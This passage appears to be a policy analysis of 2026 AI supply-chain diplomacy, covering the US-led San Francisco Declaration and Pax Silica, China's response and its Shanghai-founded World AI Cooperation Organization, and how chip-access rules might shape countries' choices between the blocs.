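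In November 2026, the United States and nine other countries (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration to protect AI technology and the infrastructure behind it. The declaration covers chips, software, materials, know-how, ports and energy systems, but it has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The countries signed it shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Park's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026).

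China's Foreign Ministry replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that China would not surrender control of critical technologies to others and that American export controls had sped up the growth of China's chip makers. Even a declaration without binding penalties thus gave Beijing an argument for self-sufficiency, which would weaken later threats to withhold chips.

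China has also been building its own group. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organisation may partly be a response to Pax Silica, but China proposed it in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began. The older chip controls and China's wish for more influence over AI rules probably mattered too.

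The two groups are not yet closed blocs. Kazakhstan belongs to both, as the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) confirms. Some of Washington's partners are also uneasy about Pax Silica. France described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

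Membership has not guaranteed easier access to chips. The State Department announced Singapore's signature on 15 November, and a day later the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold there. If a club treats members and outsiders alike on chip access, governments have little reason to choose it over a rival.

If China stayed outside an AI agreement that denied chips to non-members, countries like Kazakhstan would have to choose between joining and keeping their AI business with China. Members could no longer sell China advanced chips or let Chinese companies train large models in local data centres. Some governments would give up that business to keep their access to American technology, but others might side with China and let it use their sites and electricity. The founders could reduce this risk by publishing terms that China could accept and making clear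 that the penalties would end if it joined.
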